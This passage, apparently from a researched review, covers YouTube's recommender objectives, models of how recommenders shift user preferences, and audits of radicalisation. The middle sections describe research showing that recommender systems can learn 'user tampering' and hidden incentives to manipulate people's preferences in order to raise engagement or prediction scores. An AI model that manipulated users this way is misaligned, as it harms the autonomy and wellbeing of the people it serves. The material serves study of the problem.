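| One- and two-star survey answers | −1.89% |
| Likes | +0.53% |
| Dislikes | −1.11% |
| Dismissals | −3.03% |

The first two rows use another model's predictions of survey answers, so they could partly reflect that model's errors. The real answers moved in the same direction, and the changes in likes, dislikes and dismissals, which the engineers had not used to train the satisfaction network, were consistent with this. This is much better evidence on satisfaction than the 2016 paper offered, because the engineers changed the objective and then surveyed viewers about the results. The effects are small, but the engineers changed only one of several sources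 of candidate videos, and a separate ranking model still chose the final order.

### The Learned Ranking Function

Wu and colleagues applied the same idea to the ranking stage. YouTube had been using a formula to combine its predictions of clicks, viewing time and other responses, with weights chosen by an automated search. The Learned Ranking Function replaced this formula with a small neural network of roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers. YouTube launched it on the page where people watch videos, and later on the home page and in Shorts, its feed of short videos.

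The engineers stated the objective as a maximum with conditions:

maximise *J₁*, subject to *Jₖ* ≥ *βₖ* for every other objective *k*

*J₁* is the total satisfaction the policy is expected to produce over time, with later satisfaction discounted. Each *Jₖ* is the total for a secondary objective, and *βₖ* is the lowest acceptable level for it. Wu and colleagues don't name the secondary objectives, so outsiders can't tell what YouTube won't give up to increase satisfaction.

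To rank the videos, the engineers assume that a viewer goes down the list from the top. At each video the viewer clicks, leaves the list or moves on to the next one. For a single objective, they prove that the best order under this assumption comes from scoring each video separately:

score = *p*(click) ÷ (*p*(click) + *p*(leave)) × lift

The lift is the future reward if the viewer clicks on the video, minus the future reward if they leave the list without clicking. The fraction penalises videos that drive people away before they reach the rest of the list. An example with invented figures shows how this changes the order:

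| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click when the viewer reaches it | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that the viewer leaves | 20% | 1% |
| Lift, in satisfied minutes | 6 | 4 |
| Chance of a click × lift | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Score under the new formula | 2.0 | 3.3 |

The new formula puts B first, whereas multiplying the click chance by the lift would put A first. Putting B first is better because A makes a fifth of viewers leave before they see B. With B on top, the two videos add an average of 0.2 + 0.94 × 0.6 = 0.764 satisfied minutes, compared with 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.74 with A on top.

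Subtracting the reward for leaving matters because someone who ignores the suggestions may still go to the home page and watch something there. When the engineers set that reward to zero, satisfaction from the suggestions rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The rise came partly from viewing that would otherwise have happened on other parts of the site.

The first version of the Learned Ranking Function ranked videos by click-through rate times lift and raised the satisfaction metric by 0.21% over the old formula (95% confidence interval 0.04% to 0.38%). Replacing the click-through rate with the fraction above added another 0.66% (interval 0.60% to 0.72%).

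The engineers also automated the balance between objectives. The system occasionally moves a randomly chosen candidate to the top and uses these cases to check how well its scores correlate with each secondary outcome. It then looks for the smallest weights that keep every correlation above a set minimum. One change to the model's design had shifted a secondary objective by 13.15% before this automation, and shifted it by 1.46% afterwards.

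Wu and colleagues call their objective long-term satisfaction, but they trained the system on viewing from the past few days and ran tests lasting roughly a week. Those periods are long enough to learn that one video leads to another, but far too short to detect the kind of change that Facebook saw after two years of showing people more clickbait. Their results show only that viewers were predicted to be slightly more satisfied with their viewing during the tests.

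### The objective in 2026

YouTube still used this two-part design in 2026. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a large network that predicts clicks, saves, likes, dismissals and other responses. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then uses these predictions to decide what to recommend.

Their contribution was to predict how likely a viewer is to respond to a video in more than one way. Suppose a viewer has a 20% chance of clicking on a video and a 10% chance of saving it. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be 2%, but it might be 5%. The difference can be informative because people may save a video they expect to watch repeatedly, but not one they want to see only once. Adding such predictions to the "Up next" system raised valued watch time across YouTube by 0.08% and cut low-quality impressions by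 0.42%.

When YouTube applied the same method to notifications, it sent 7.21% fewer of them, yet daily users rose by 0.17%, valued watch time rose by 0.19%, and 1.05% fewer people opted out. Sending fewer notifications was better for the company and, on these measures, for its users. But Zhang and colleagues withhold the exact definitions of some metrics as proprietary, and say they chose which metrics to report to illustrate gains in both engagement and satisfaction. For one of the home-page tests, they report home-page engagement, Shorts engagement and low-quality impressions, but not valued watch time.

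In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, Todd Beaupré, YouTube's director of growth and discovery, described the objective as long-term user value, which the company judges by whether people return and feel that YouTube was worth their time. He said that no single metric measures value well. For example, someone may keep watching a video because they are waiting for a payoff that never comes. He said the weights of these metrics differ between people and from moment to moment, and that viewing time may be more informative on a television, while a like may be more informative on a phone, where the button is easier to press.

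Beaupré also rejected the idea that YouTube pushes people towards longer videos. He said people who watch on televisions want longer videos, and the system responds to this demand. PPC Land points out that he gave no data, and that YouTube had changed its home page in ways that favoured Shorts. Outsiders can't separate what viewers wanted from what the company's layout encouraged.

The objective is also hard to work out from the recommendations. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) examined 106 recorded sessions in which the video a person watched next was among 30 candidates. YouTube tended to rank that video above the others, but it ranked a candidate with nearly identical content no better than chance. Similarity of subject was therefore at most one influence on the ranking, and the researchers concluded that they could not observe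 the others. The sessions came from only 18 people, and the selection favoured videos that YouTube was promoting steadily.

### Videos that satisfaction doesn't rule out

A viewer can be very satisfied with a false or hateful video, so YouTube does not rely on satisfaction alone. In 2019 it began to demote what it calls borderline content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Its examples include claims that the moon landing was faked or that orange juice can cure cancer. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, with help from experts such as doctors on medical subjects. YouTube trains classifiers on these judgements, runs the classifiers on every video and demotes those marked as borderline. For news and information, it also promotes videos that score highly for authority.

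YouTube reports that the 2019 change led to a 70% drop in US watch time on borderline videos that it recommended from channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. By 2021 the company put viewing of borderline videos that came from its recommendations at "significantly below 1%", and it aimed to keep such views under 0.5% of all views on the site.

A fall of 70% is large, though a company can plausibly greatly reduce the reach of videos it stops recommending. But YouTube didn't publish the amount of viewing before or after, and the figure leaves out subscribers, who are probably the most committed audience. The figure also depends on the same kind of classification to identify borderline viewing, so if the classifiers miss a misleading video, the system may go on recommending it without affecting the reported total.

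YouTube denies that borderline videos help its business. It says that most viewers don't want them recommended, and that it has seen no evidence that they are more engaging on average. Flat-Earth videos outnumber round-Earth ones, for instance, but get far fewer views each. Many advertisers refuse to appear beside borderline content, so YouTube can lose revenue when people watch it. The company also cites independent studies which found that its recommendations don't steer viewers towards extremes.

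The company's strongest figure on this point is the 0.5% gain in watch time from demoting tabloid-style videos in 2015. It gives no equivalent figure for borderline videos, which may have a different audience. Average engagement is also the wrong test for a personalised system, which can recommend a video only to the few people who will watch it for hours.

### Whose satisfaction counts

The same problem affects satisfaction ratings. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher who studies YouTube, told Bergen and Shaw that viewers of extreme channels are often "preaching to the choir". She pointed to Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. A model trained on such responses would correctly predict that the channel's fans will be satisfied.

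YouTube replies that, in surveys, only a very small portion of viewers find borderline content satisfying. A personalised system would therefore keep it away from most people but still recommend it to those few. Beaupré defended the underlying principle in 2026, saying that if he likes a video, other people's dislike of it shouldn't stop him from seeing it. That rule is reasonable for videos about jazz or chess, but other videos may harm people besides the viewer. Satisfaction surveys don't include those people, so YouTube has to rely on its classifiers for such videos.

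Viewers can also use ratings to protest. After YouTube released its review of the year in December 2018, a great many pressed the dislike button in frustration at the company's policies towards video makers. Likes and dislikes may therefore express loyalty or anger towards a channel, company or cause, as well as an opinion of one video.

Low response rates make surveys less reliable too. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that most survey answers were high, and suggested that people may reply more often about things they enjoyed. Suppose 7,000 of 10,000 viewers are satisfied and 2.5% of them answer, while only 1% of the 3,000 dissatisfied viewers do. YouTube would receive 175 satisfied answers and 30 dissatisfied ones, and would conclude that 85% of viewers were satisfied when only 70% were.

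Christakopoulou and colleagues gave low ratings three to five times the usual weight in training, which helped the network to recognise unsatisfying videos. They then adjusted its predictions to match the proportions in the answers they had received, so any bias in who replied would remain. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) mentions another remedy, giving extra weight to answers from people who were unlikely to reply. In the example, counting each dissatisfied answer two and a half times would restore the true share of 70%. But a company can calculate such weights only if it can predict from its records who will reply. If people stay silent because they are unhappy, and nothing in their behaviour shows it, the bias persists.

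The surveys also ask viewers to rate videos one at a time. Somebody could give five stars to each of a dozen videos and still wish they had gone to bed two hours earlier. Goodrow wrote that YouTube doesn't want viewers to regret the time they spend, but valued watch time would count that evening as valuable. A survey about the evening as a whole, sent the next morning to randomly assigned groups, could detect such regret. None of the YouTube papers from 2019, 2024 and 2026 reports one. They report results on YouTube's own measures of engagement and satisfaction, which outsiders can't check because they don't have the survey answers or the full definitions of the measures.

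YouTube still uses the older measure in places. In December 2025 it extended its tool for testing alternative thumbnails so that video makers could test titles too. The tool picks the winner by watch time per impression, the quantity that the 2016 ranking network was built to predict.

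## Theories of how a recommender changes its users, 2018 to 2026

YouTube now trains its recommender on the results of whole sequences of recommendations, so in theory the system could do better by changing what viewers want. Researchers have modelled several ways that recommendations could cause such a change, called a preference shift. In other models, the recommender leaves users worse off even though their tastes never change.

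### Learning from its own recommendations

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 people with fixed tastes. At each step, ten new items appeared and each person chose one item, based partly on how high it ranked in their recommendations and partly on a fairly accurate estimate of how much they would enjoy it. The researchers knew how much each person would actually enjoy every item, so they could compare ordinary recommenders with an ideal one that ranked items by true enjoyment.

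They trained the ordinary recommenders in two ways. Some learned once, from 50 steps in which people saw new items in random order, and then ran unchanged for another 50. Others started after ten steps and then retrained at every step, using all the choices so far, including those that earlier recommendations had influenced.

Chaney and colleagues measured how alike people's behaviour became by pairing each person with the most similar other user. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Two people who have each chosen ten items, five of them the same, score 5 ÷ 15, or a third. After a single round of training, behaviour became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, behaviour kept becoming more alike, but people's enjoyment didn't rise to match. Those who lost the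 most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to those of the user they were paired with.

A recommender can narrow what people watch without changing their tastes, because it is retrained on choices that its own recommendations influenced. Suppose someone would enjoy folk and jazz equally, but the first recommendations happen to be mostly folk. The listener picks folk, and the system, retrained on that choice, recommends even less jazz. The listener would still enjoy jazz, but the data no longer shows it. A log that shows someone watching fewer subjects every year therefore doesn't prove that their interests have narrowed.

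In a preliminary test, weighting the choices differently to correct for the system's influence reduced the effect and increased enjoyment. YouTube's engineers use a related correction when they train on records from older systems.

### When watching changes interest

The loop becomes stronger if tastes change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a viewer watches 30% of the chess videos a site recommends and 20% of the cookery videos. The site recommends 100 of these videos a month, and each one she watches raises the percentage for its subject by 0.1 points. If the site divides its recommendations in proportion to the two percentages, it starts with 60 chess videos and 40 cookery videos. She watches 18 of the chess videos and 8 of the cookery videos, so the percentages rise to 31.8% and 20.8%. The next month, the site recommends slightly more chess, and she watches slightly more of it.

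| How the site divides its recommendations | Interest in chess after a year | Interest in cookery after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 54% | 36% |
| In proportion to her interest | 62% | 31% |
| Only her favourite subject | 94% | 20% |

The gap between the two subjects starts at 10 points and grows to 18, 31 or 74, depending on the rule. It grows even when the site divides its recommendations equally, because she watches more of the chess videos. Her interests diverge because of how she responds to what she watches, and the recommender affects how fast this happens.

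Interests may also fade. Under the last rule, her interest in chess grows by a tenth every month. If it also falls a fifth of the way back to its original 30% each month, it levels off at 60%. If it falls only a twentieth of the way back, it keeps growing until it reaches 100%. The long-run result depends on how quickly new interests fade, which a site can't measure directly from its logs.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give the general rule for loops of this kind:

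next interest = (1 + *k*) × present interest + *b*

Interest settles if *k* is between −2 and 0 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 0. In the two cases with fading, *k* is −0.1 and 0.05.

Jiang and colleagues also prove results for interests that change partly at random. They call an interest "weakly degenerate" if, given unlimited time, it moves arbitrarily far from its starting point, and "strongly degenerate" if it also stays away. For weak degeneracy, it is nearly enough that a high interest always has some chance of rising further and a low one some chance of falling further. Even an interest that nearly always stays close to its starting point, but very occasionally makes a large jump, would count as weakly degenerate. Strong degeneracy is closer to what people mean by an obsession, and it requires extreme interests to become more extreme on average.

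In one simulation, a system showed a user five items at a time out of 100, for 5,000 steps. Each click raised the user's interest in an item by a small fixed amount, and each refusal lowered it by the same amount. Under every recommender except a random one, the user's strongest interests and the recommendations soon narrowed to about five items. Random recommendations also pushed interests towards extremes, but much more slowly. Better predictions made the problem worse. A recommender with perfect knowledge of the user's current interests pushed them towards extremes faster than two that had to learn them from clicks.

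The best remedies Jiang and colleagues found were to keep showing users random items and to keep adding new ones, at a steady rate or faster, so that no single item came up too often. YouTube's constant supply of new videos may not be enough, because an "item" in this model can also be a whole category, and more chess videos don't add a new category.

### Systems that gain by changing people

In the theories described so far, a recommender changes its users only as a side effect. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, ask when a system would learn to change them because doing so improves its performance. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in a system's data that the system itself causes. A news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by predicting better or by making its readers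 more predictable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two. It can make readers more predictable by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict.

Whether a recommender learns to change its users' preferences depends largely on how far ahead its training counts rewards. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses a simulation to show why. The simulated system makes 30 recommendations to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source of political articles. One left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from each of the other two sources. Every right-wing article this user sees makes later left-wing ones more appealing.

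Suppose the first right-wing article raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing article from 40% to 42%. The right-wing article itself has a 10% chance of a click, so recommending it instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks now and gains 0.02 on every left-wing article afterwards. A system that maximises only the next click never recommends it. A system that plans ahead gets more clicks by recommending it whenever more than 15 left-wing recommendations will follow, since 15 × 0.02 = 0.3.

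Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a planning system by Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each possible action. In the first quarter of the session, the system showed left-wing users mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their leaning. It recommended mainly right-wing articles in the second quarter and left-wing ones in the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, whose tastes it couldn't change, it recommended what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with four types of user not included in the training.

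They call this "user tampering". By their definition, a system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it would have learned to recommend something else had recommendations been unable to affect what users want.

The researchers wrote the polarising effect into the simulation, so the result shows that a system can find and use such an effect, but not that the effect exists. Tampering also brought little benefit, because a simple rule that chose the first ten recommendations at random and then kept to the source with the best record earned similar rewards. This suggests that a company might give up little by choosing a safer method. But training runs repeatedly arrived at the tampering strategy, so the company can't count on training alone to find the safer method.

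*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) reports that planning ahead significantly increased engagement in live tests on YouTube, although this gain could come from ordering videos better rather than from changing users' tastes. The ranking system that Wu and colleagues described in 2024 learned from a few days of viewing, so it is hard to see how its training could reward a change in users that increases engagement only months later.

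Making a system look only one step ahead does not fully prevent it from acting in ways that bring later rewards. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains an extra point in the next round. A learner that counts only the present round should never cooperate, and ordinary one-step learners almost never did. The researchers then trained many of them side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate kept collecting the delayed points, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations, cooperation often took over, although no learner was planning ahead.

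When the researchers applied this selection to a toy news recommender, its predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further than with ordinary training. To stop each learner from benefiting from its own earlier influence, they constantly moved it between different copies of the environment. This largely solved the problem in the game but didn't work well for the news recommender. Here too, the researchers had built in the tendency of readers' interests to change.

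Companies choose between versions of a recommender by running A/B tests and keeping the winner. Longer tests are better at revealing slow damage, but they also give a version enough time to benefit from gradually making its users more habitual or predictable. If the company judges the test by engagement, that version may win.

### Predicting a shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that a company should estimate how a new recommender would change its users before launching it, and penalise the recommender for unwanted changes. They train a model on past recommendations and choices to infer what each user wanted at each moment and how those preferences changed. The model then simulates how users would respond to the new recommender. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the method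 must assume a rule for how preferences determine choices.

Carroll and colleagues score the items a user picks in three ways: by the preferences the user has at the time, by the ones the user started with, and by the ones the user would have developed under random recommendations. They call the last "natural" preferences. If a recommender turns a chess fan into a poker fan, poker videos score well by current preferences and badly by the original ones. To penalise the shift, the researchers train the system on all three scores with equal weight, instead of on the first alone. These are their results in simulation:

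| System | Score by current preferences | Score by initial preferences | Score by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks one step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement by 31%, but users gained nothing from it, judged by their original preferences. The one-step system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, though less strongly. With the penalty, the planning system kept users' preferences much closer to the original ones.

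With the penalty, engagement was about 30% lower than with the planning system that had no penalty, and 8% lower than with the plain one-step system. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but managers at a company like Kuaishou, where a typical improvement in watch time is about 0.1%, would consider either figure very large. The researchers had deliberately made some preferences easier to satisfy than others, so that changing users would increase engagement. On a real platform, both the engagement gained by manipulating users and the engagement lost by preventing it could be much smaller.

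The estimates were accurate enough for a company to choose the better system, but they understated how bad the other one was. For an unpenalised planning system trained on simulated users, the learned model predicted a combined score of 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the penalised version, it predicted 15.15, close to the true 15.52.

### More viewing, less value

A recommender can also leave people worse off without changing what they want. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the user's impulsive self, and *q* is the chance that the reflective self still has more to gain. The average value of an item to the reflective self is *v*, and *W* is the value of whatever else the person could have done in that time.

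A session then has two parts. The reflective self gains *v* − *W* from each item, for an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) items. After it has had enough, the impulsive self may keep going for an average of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) more items, each of which wastes time worth *W*:

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) + *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − *W*) ÷ (1 − *q*) − *pW* ÷ (1 − *p*)

The table uses invented values of *v* = 3 and *W* = 1.

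| *p* (hard to put down) | *q* (worth continuing) | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |

Across the first four rows, the site makes its content harder to put down, and sessions get longer while the user gets less out of them. In the last row, sessions double in length because the content stays worthwhile for longer, and the user's gain doubles too. If *p* rises above about 0.91 while *q* stays at 0.8, a visit leaves the user worse off and the user stops coming. The company would see viewing climb steadily and then suddenly stop. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can vary only how hard its content is to put down, the setting that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no net value.

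Longer sessions can also be worth less, even for users with no lack of self-control, when each item delivers less and users need more of them. For example, a series of instructional videos might cover what one short video could have explained. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to the best policy for users if none of the content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable.

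Under this model, a company could find out which situation it is in by surveying people after sessions of different lengths to see whether longer ones leave them more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop watching.

The model assumes that the reflective self decides whether to visit the site at all and knows what a visit is worth on average, so in the model nobody keeps returning to a site that makes them worse off. This assumption makes the model more optimistic than it looks, and it doesn't fit someone who opens an app out of habit fifty times a day.

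### Users who resist or steer

Most of these models treat users as passive, although people can ignore recommendations or try to influence them. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. Each opinion is a number between −1 and 1. A person's next opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, the opinions of people around them and, if they click, the recommended content.

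Suppose that, without social influence, someone's opinion starts at 0 and a site always recommends content at 1. Their next opinion gives a weight of 50% to their original opinion, 30% to their current opinion and 20% to the content. If they always click, their opinion settles at about 0.29. If they stop clicking, it falls to 0.11 after one step and 0.04 after two.

In Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model, reactive users cut their chance of clicking by a fixed factor whenever their opinion has moved too far from where it began. The researchers prove that if the recommendations and the opinions of others are far enough from the original opinion, the chance of clicking falls towards zero. Such users limit their drift but lose whatever they enjoyed about the content, so the strategy suits only people who care enough about keeping their opinions. It also requires them to notice the drift. Someone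 whose views have changed gradually over two years may think they always held them, or that they have learned something. A person who stops clicking can also still absorb the content through friends who haven't stopped.

Users can also act together to influence a recommender. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately like or watch material they think a platform suppresses. In their model, a recommender learns only the strongest patterns in its data, so it may miss a small group's tastes entirely and recommend popular items instead. Members of the majority can correct this by interacting with something the small group likes. This extra activity has to be large enough for the system to detect the pattern, but not so large that the system classifies the campaigners as members of the small group.

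The researchers tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads, using a language model they had trained to recommend young-adult books. They altered the records so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked the most popular titles also added one of ten niche books, along with earlier books by the same authors. Recommendations for readers with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Most organisers could not hope to recruit nearly that many mainstream readers, so this tests the mechanism more than a realistic protest.

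Such campaigns may also benefit the platform they protest against, because they add engagement and improve its recommendations. Fedorova and colleagues surveyed 100 people, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with something, or avoided doing so, to influence what others saw. If that is at all typical, platforms are mistaking some attempts to steer the system for evidence of a person's taste.

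### What the models assume about people

The conclusions of these models depend heavily on their rules for how people change, and the rules differ.

| Model | How tastes or opinions move |
|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | They stay fixed |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | They stay fixed, but impulse and reflection disagree |
| Jiang and colleagues | Each click or refusal moves interest, and nothing pulls it back |
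| Krueger and colleagues | Seeing a topic in the top position always raises interest in it |
| Kasirzadeh and Evans | Articles from the other side strengthen the user's own leaning |
| Carroll and colleagues | Users move towards tastes that are easier to satisfy |
| Mollabagher and Naghizadeh | Clicking moves opinions, and the original opinion pulls them back |

Some of these rules contradict each other. If a left-wing reader sees a right-wing article, the rule used by Krueger and colleagues increases the reader's interest in right-wing articles, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule increases interest in left-wing ones. Each rule draws on studies of real people. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that people find a false news story more believable after they have seen it before, while Kasirzadeh and Evans cite evidence that exposure to opposing views can increase polarization. Both effects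 may occur, in different people or with different material. But a simulation needs values for how often each effect occurs, how strong it is and how long it lasts, and the researchers mostly had to choose these themselves.

The models are therefore good evidence that certain training methods would exploit an effect on users if it existed, but weak evidence of how much YouTube or any other service has changed its users. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much unwanted influence on preferences occurs in practice. Viewing records alone can't measure this influence, because behaviour can change while tastes stay the same, as Chaney and colleagues showed. Researchers also need a separate measure of what people want or believe, such as the surveys used in experiments on attitudes.

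### Which changes of taste are wrong

Even a perfect measurement of preference shifts would not show which ones are harmful. If someone learns to like jazz because a music service kept recommending it, their preferences have shifted, but hardly anyone would object.

Judging recommendations by a person's initial preferences counts a new taste for jazz as a loss. Carroll and colleagues call this standard very crude, and they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are. They therefore also use natural preferences, which would ideally be the tastes people would develop if they could see everything available and had time to consider it. Random recommendations are a practical substitute, but they aren't neutral. By YouTube's own account, flat-Earth videos outnumber round-Earth ones, so a random selection would contain more flat-Earth videos. A random selection from a large music catalogue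 might also never include the jazz a person would have loved.

Kasirzadeh and Evans define tampering by the system's strategy rather than the user's tastes. But a music service that recommends an accessible album to prepare the listener for a difficult one also meets their definition, because it chooses the first album for its effect on taste, as a good music teacher would. A one-step system that happens to turn a mild interest in dieting into an obsession would not count as tampering, because its training never took that effect into account.

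Krueger and colleagues propose removing the system's incentive to change people without requiring it to preserve their preferences. They point out that people should remain free to change their minds, for instance when they meet good arguments or evidence. An advantage is that a company doesn't have to decide which tastes are good. The proposal would deal with deliberate steering but not the dieting case.

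Kleinberg and colleagues use the standard of what users themselves judge to be good on reflection. By that standard, an interest in jazz is fine if the listener is glad of it, but an obsession with dieting is not if the viewer wishes it would stop. But recommendations may also change people's considered judgements. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy theory may sincerely say that the videos were worth watching.

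Asking people in advance would help with that case. Most people would not mind learning to like jazz, but many would object to coming to believe that the moon landing was faked. Yet people also object in advance to views that they later adopt for good reasons. A voter might be dismayed to hear that she will change her mind about nuclear power, and then be persuaded by sound evidence. How she came to change her mind is what matters in her case, and none of these models can represent that. Their rules for how preferences change take account of what people see or click on, but do not distinguish evidence that persuades someone from repetition that wears them down.

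## Tests of whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos, 2018 to 2026

The best-known claim that a recommender changes people's beliefs is that YouTube draws ordinary viewers into political extremism. Guillaume Chaslot and Zeynep Tufekci made this claim prominent in early 2018. Chaslot, a software engineer who had worked on YouTube's recommendations, told the *Guardian* in February that a system built to maximise watch time would favour false and divisive videos because they hold people's attention. In March Tufekci, a sociologist, wrote in the *New York Times* that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

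While Tufekci was watching recordings of Donald Trump's rallies for her research, YouTube began recommending white-supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account and watched left-wing politicians, and YouTube recommended conspiracy theories about secret government agencies. She saw the same pattern with harmless subjects. Videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism, and videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. She proposed that people are drawn to a stronger version of whatever they already watch, and that software optimised for viewing time had learned this pattern.

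Before the US election of 2016, Chaslot used a program to search YouTube for the two candidates' names, follow the recommendations beside the results, and repeat this from the recommended videos. The *Guardian* examined the 1,000 videos the program found recommended most often, and counted 551 that favoured Trump and 92 that favoured Hillary Clinton. YouTube rejected the method and the conclusions. The count suggests that the recommendations were lopsided, but a video that favours a candidate isn't necessarily extreme, and nobody knew how many videos of each kind there were to recommend.

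The claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalise people requires four things to be true: YouTube recommends extreme videos, its recommendations become more extreme as a person keeps watching, the person chooses those videos over the others on the page, and watching them changes the person's opinions. Many of the studies that seem to contradict each other tested different parts of this claim.

### Following people through their comments

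In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2020), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues looked for people who had moved towards extreme channels. They collected 330,925 videos and more than 72 million comments from 349 channels. They sorted the political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web" of commentators opposed to progressive ideas, the more provocative "alt-lite", and the openly white-nationalist "alt-right". They used mainstream media channels as a comparison.

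Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder channels. People who started with mainstream media made the same move less often. This is evidence that some viewers' interests became more extreme over several years, but it doesn't show that a large share of the milder channels' commenters moved. To use invented figures, if 100,000 people comment on the milder channels and 1,000 of them later comment on alt-right ones, only 1% have moved, even if those 1,000 make up half of all alt-right commenters.

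Comments also don't show how a person found a video. Someone may have come to the alt-right through a friend, a guest appearance on a milder channel or another website. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore examined more than two million recommendations from mid-2019, collected without any viewing history. Alt-lite videos were easy to reach from the Intellectual Dark Web, but alt-right videos could be reached only through recommended channels, not recommended videos.

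### What an artificial account is shown

In *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues gave viewing histories to 100,000 sock puppets, which are automated browsers that pose as viewers. Each one watched 100 videos for 30 seconds each, all from one political category on a scale from very left to very right. It then recorded its home page and followed the "Up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

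The researchers placed each video on a political scale by looking at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) accounts those people followed:

slant = (*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

With 15 right-wing follows and five left-wing ones, the slant is (15 − 5) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Anything from 0.6 to 1 counted as very right, and anything below −0.6 as very left. The scale measures how partisan a video's audience is, not how extreme its content is. A Republican senator's speech that only Republicans share would score close to 1, as would a white-nationalist video.

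The home page largely reflected what an account had watched. For very-right accounts, the first recommendation was also very right 65.5% of the time, and for very-left accounts it was very left 58% of the time. Over the first eight recommendations, these figures fell to 48% and 33.6%. About 16% of very-left accounts and 8% of very-right ones got a first recommendation from the other side.

Following the "Up next" trail changed much less. Over 20 steps, the average slant moved from 0.77 to 0.79 among the very-right videos that very-right accounts saw, and from −0.75 to −0.79 among the very-left videos that very-left accounts saw. Haroon and colleagues consider these shifts too small to matter for democracy. The averages had little room to move, because they included only videos already beyond 0.6 in either direction. For very-right accounts, the share of very-right recommendations was 1.7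 times its starting level after one step and about 1.4 times after 20. Very-left accounts showed no lasting increase in very-left recommendations, so neither pattern looks much like a steady move toward extreme videos.

To look for extremism itself, the researchers used lists of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had classed as problematic. The share of recommendations that led to these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, probably because the lists covered fewer of the channels further along the trail. Although these shares were low, about 36% of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, because each account received about 80 recommendations along its trail.

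The accounts' politics made little difference. Over the whole trail, problematic channels made up about 1.4% of the recommendations to very-right accounts and 1.0% of those to centrist ones. The lists of problematic channels are also broad, and include socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white-identity channels. A viewer could therefore be recommended a "problematic" channel that most people would not call extremist.

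Haroon and colleagues also found signs of a tilt to the right. For centrist accounts, 44% of first recommendations were right or very right, and 30% were centrist. When the researchers gave about 30 accounts an even mix of very-left and very-right videos with some centrist ones, the home page leaned heavily right. This could come from the ranking or from a larger supply of popular right-wing videos, and the study's design can't separate the two.

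### Why an artificial account can overstate the effect

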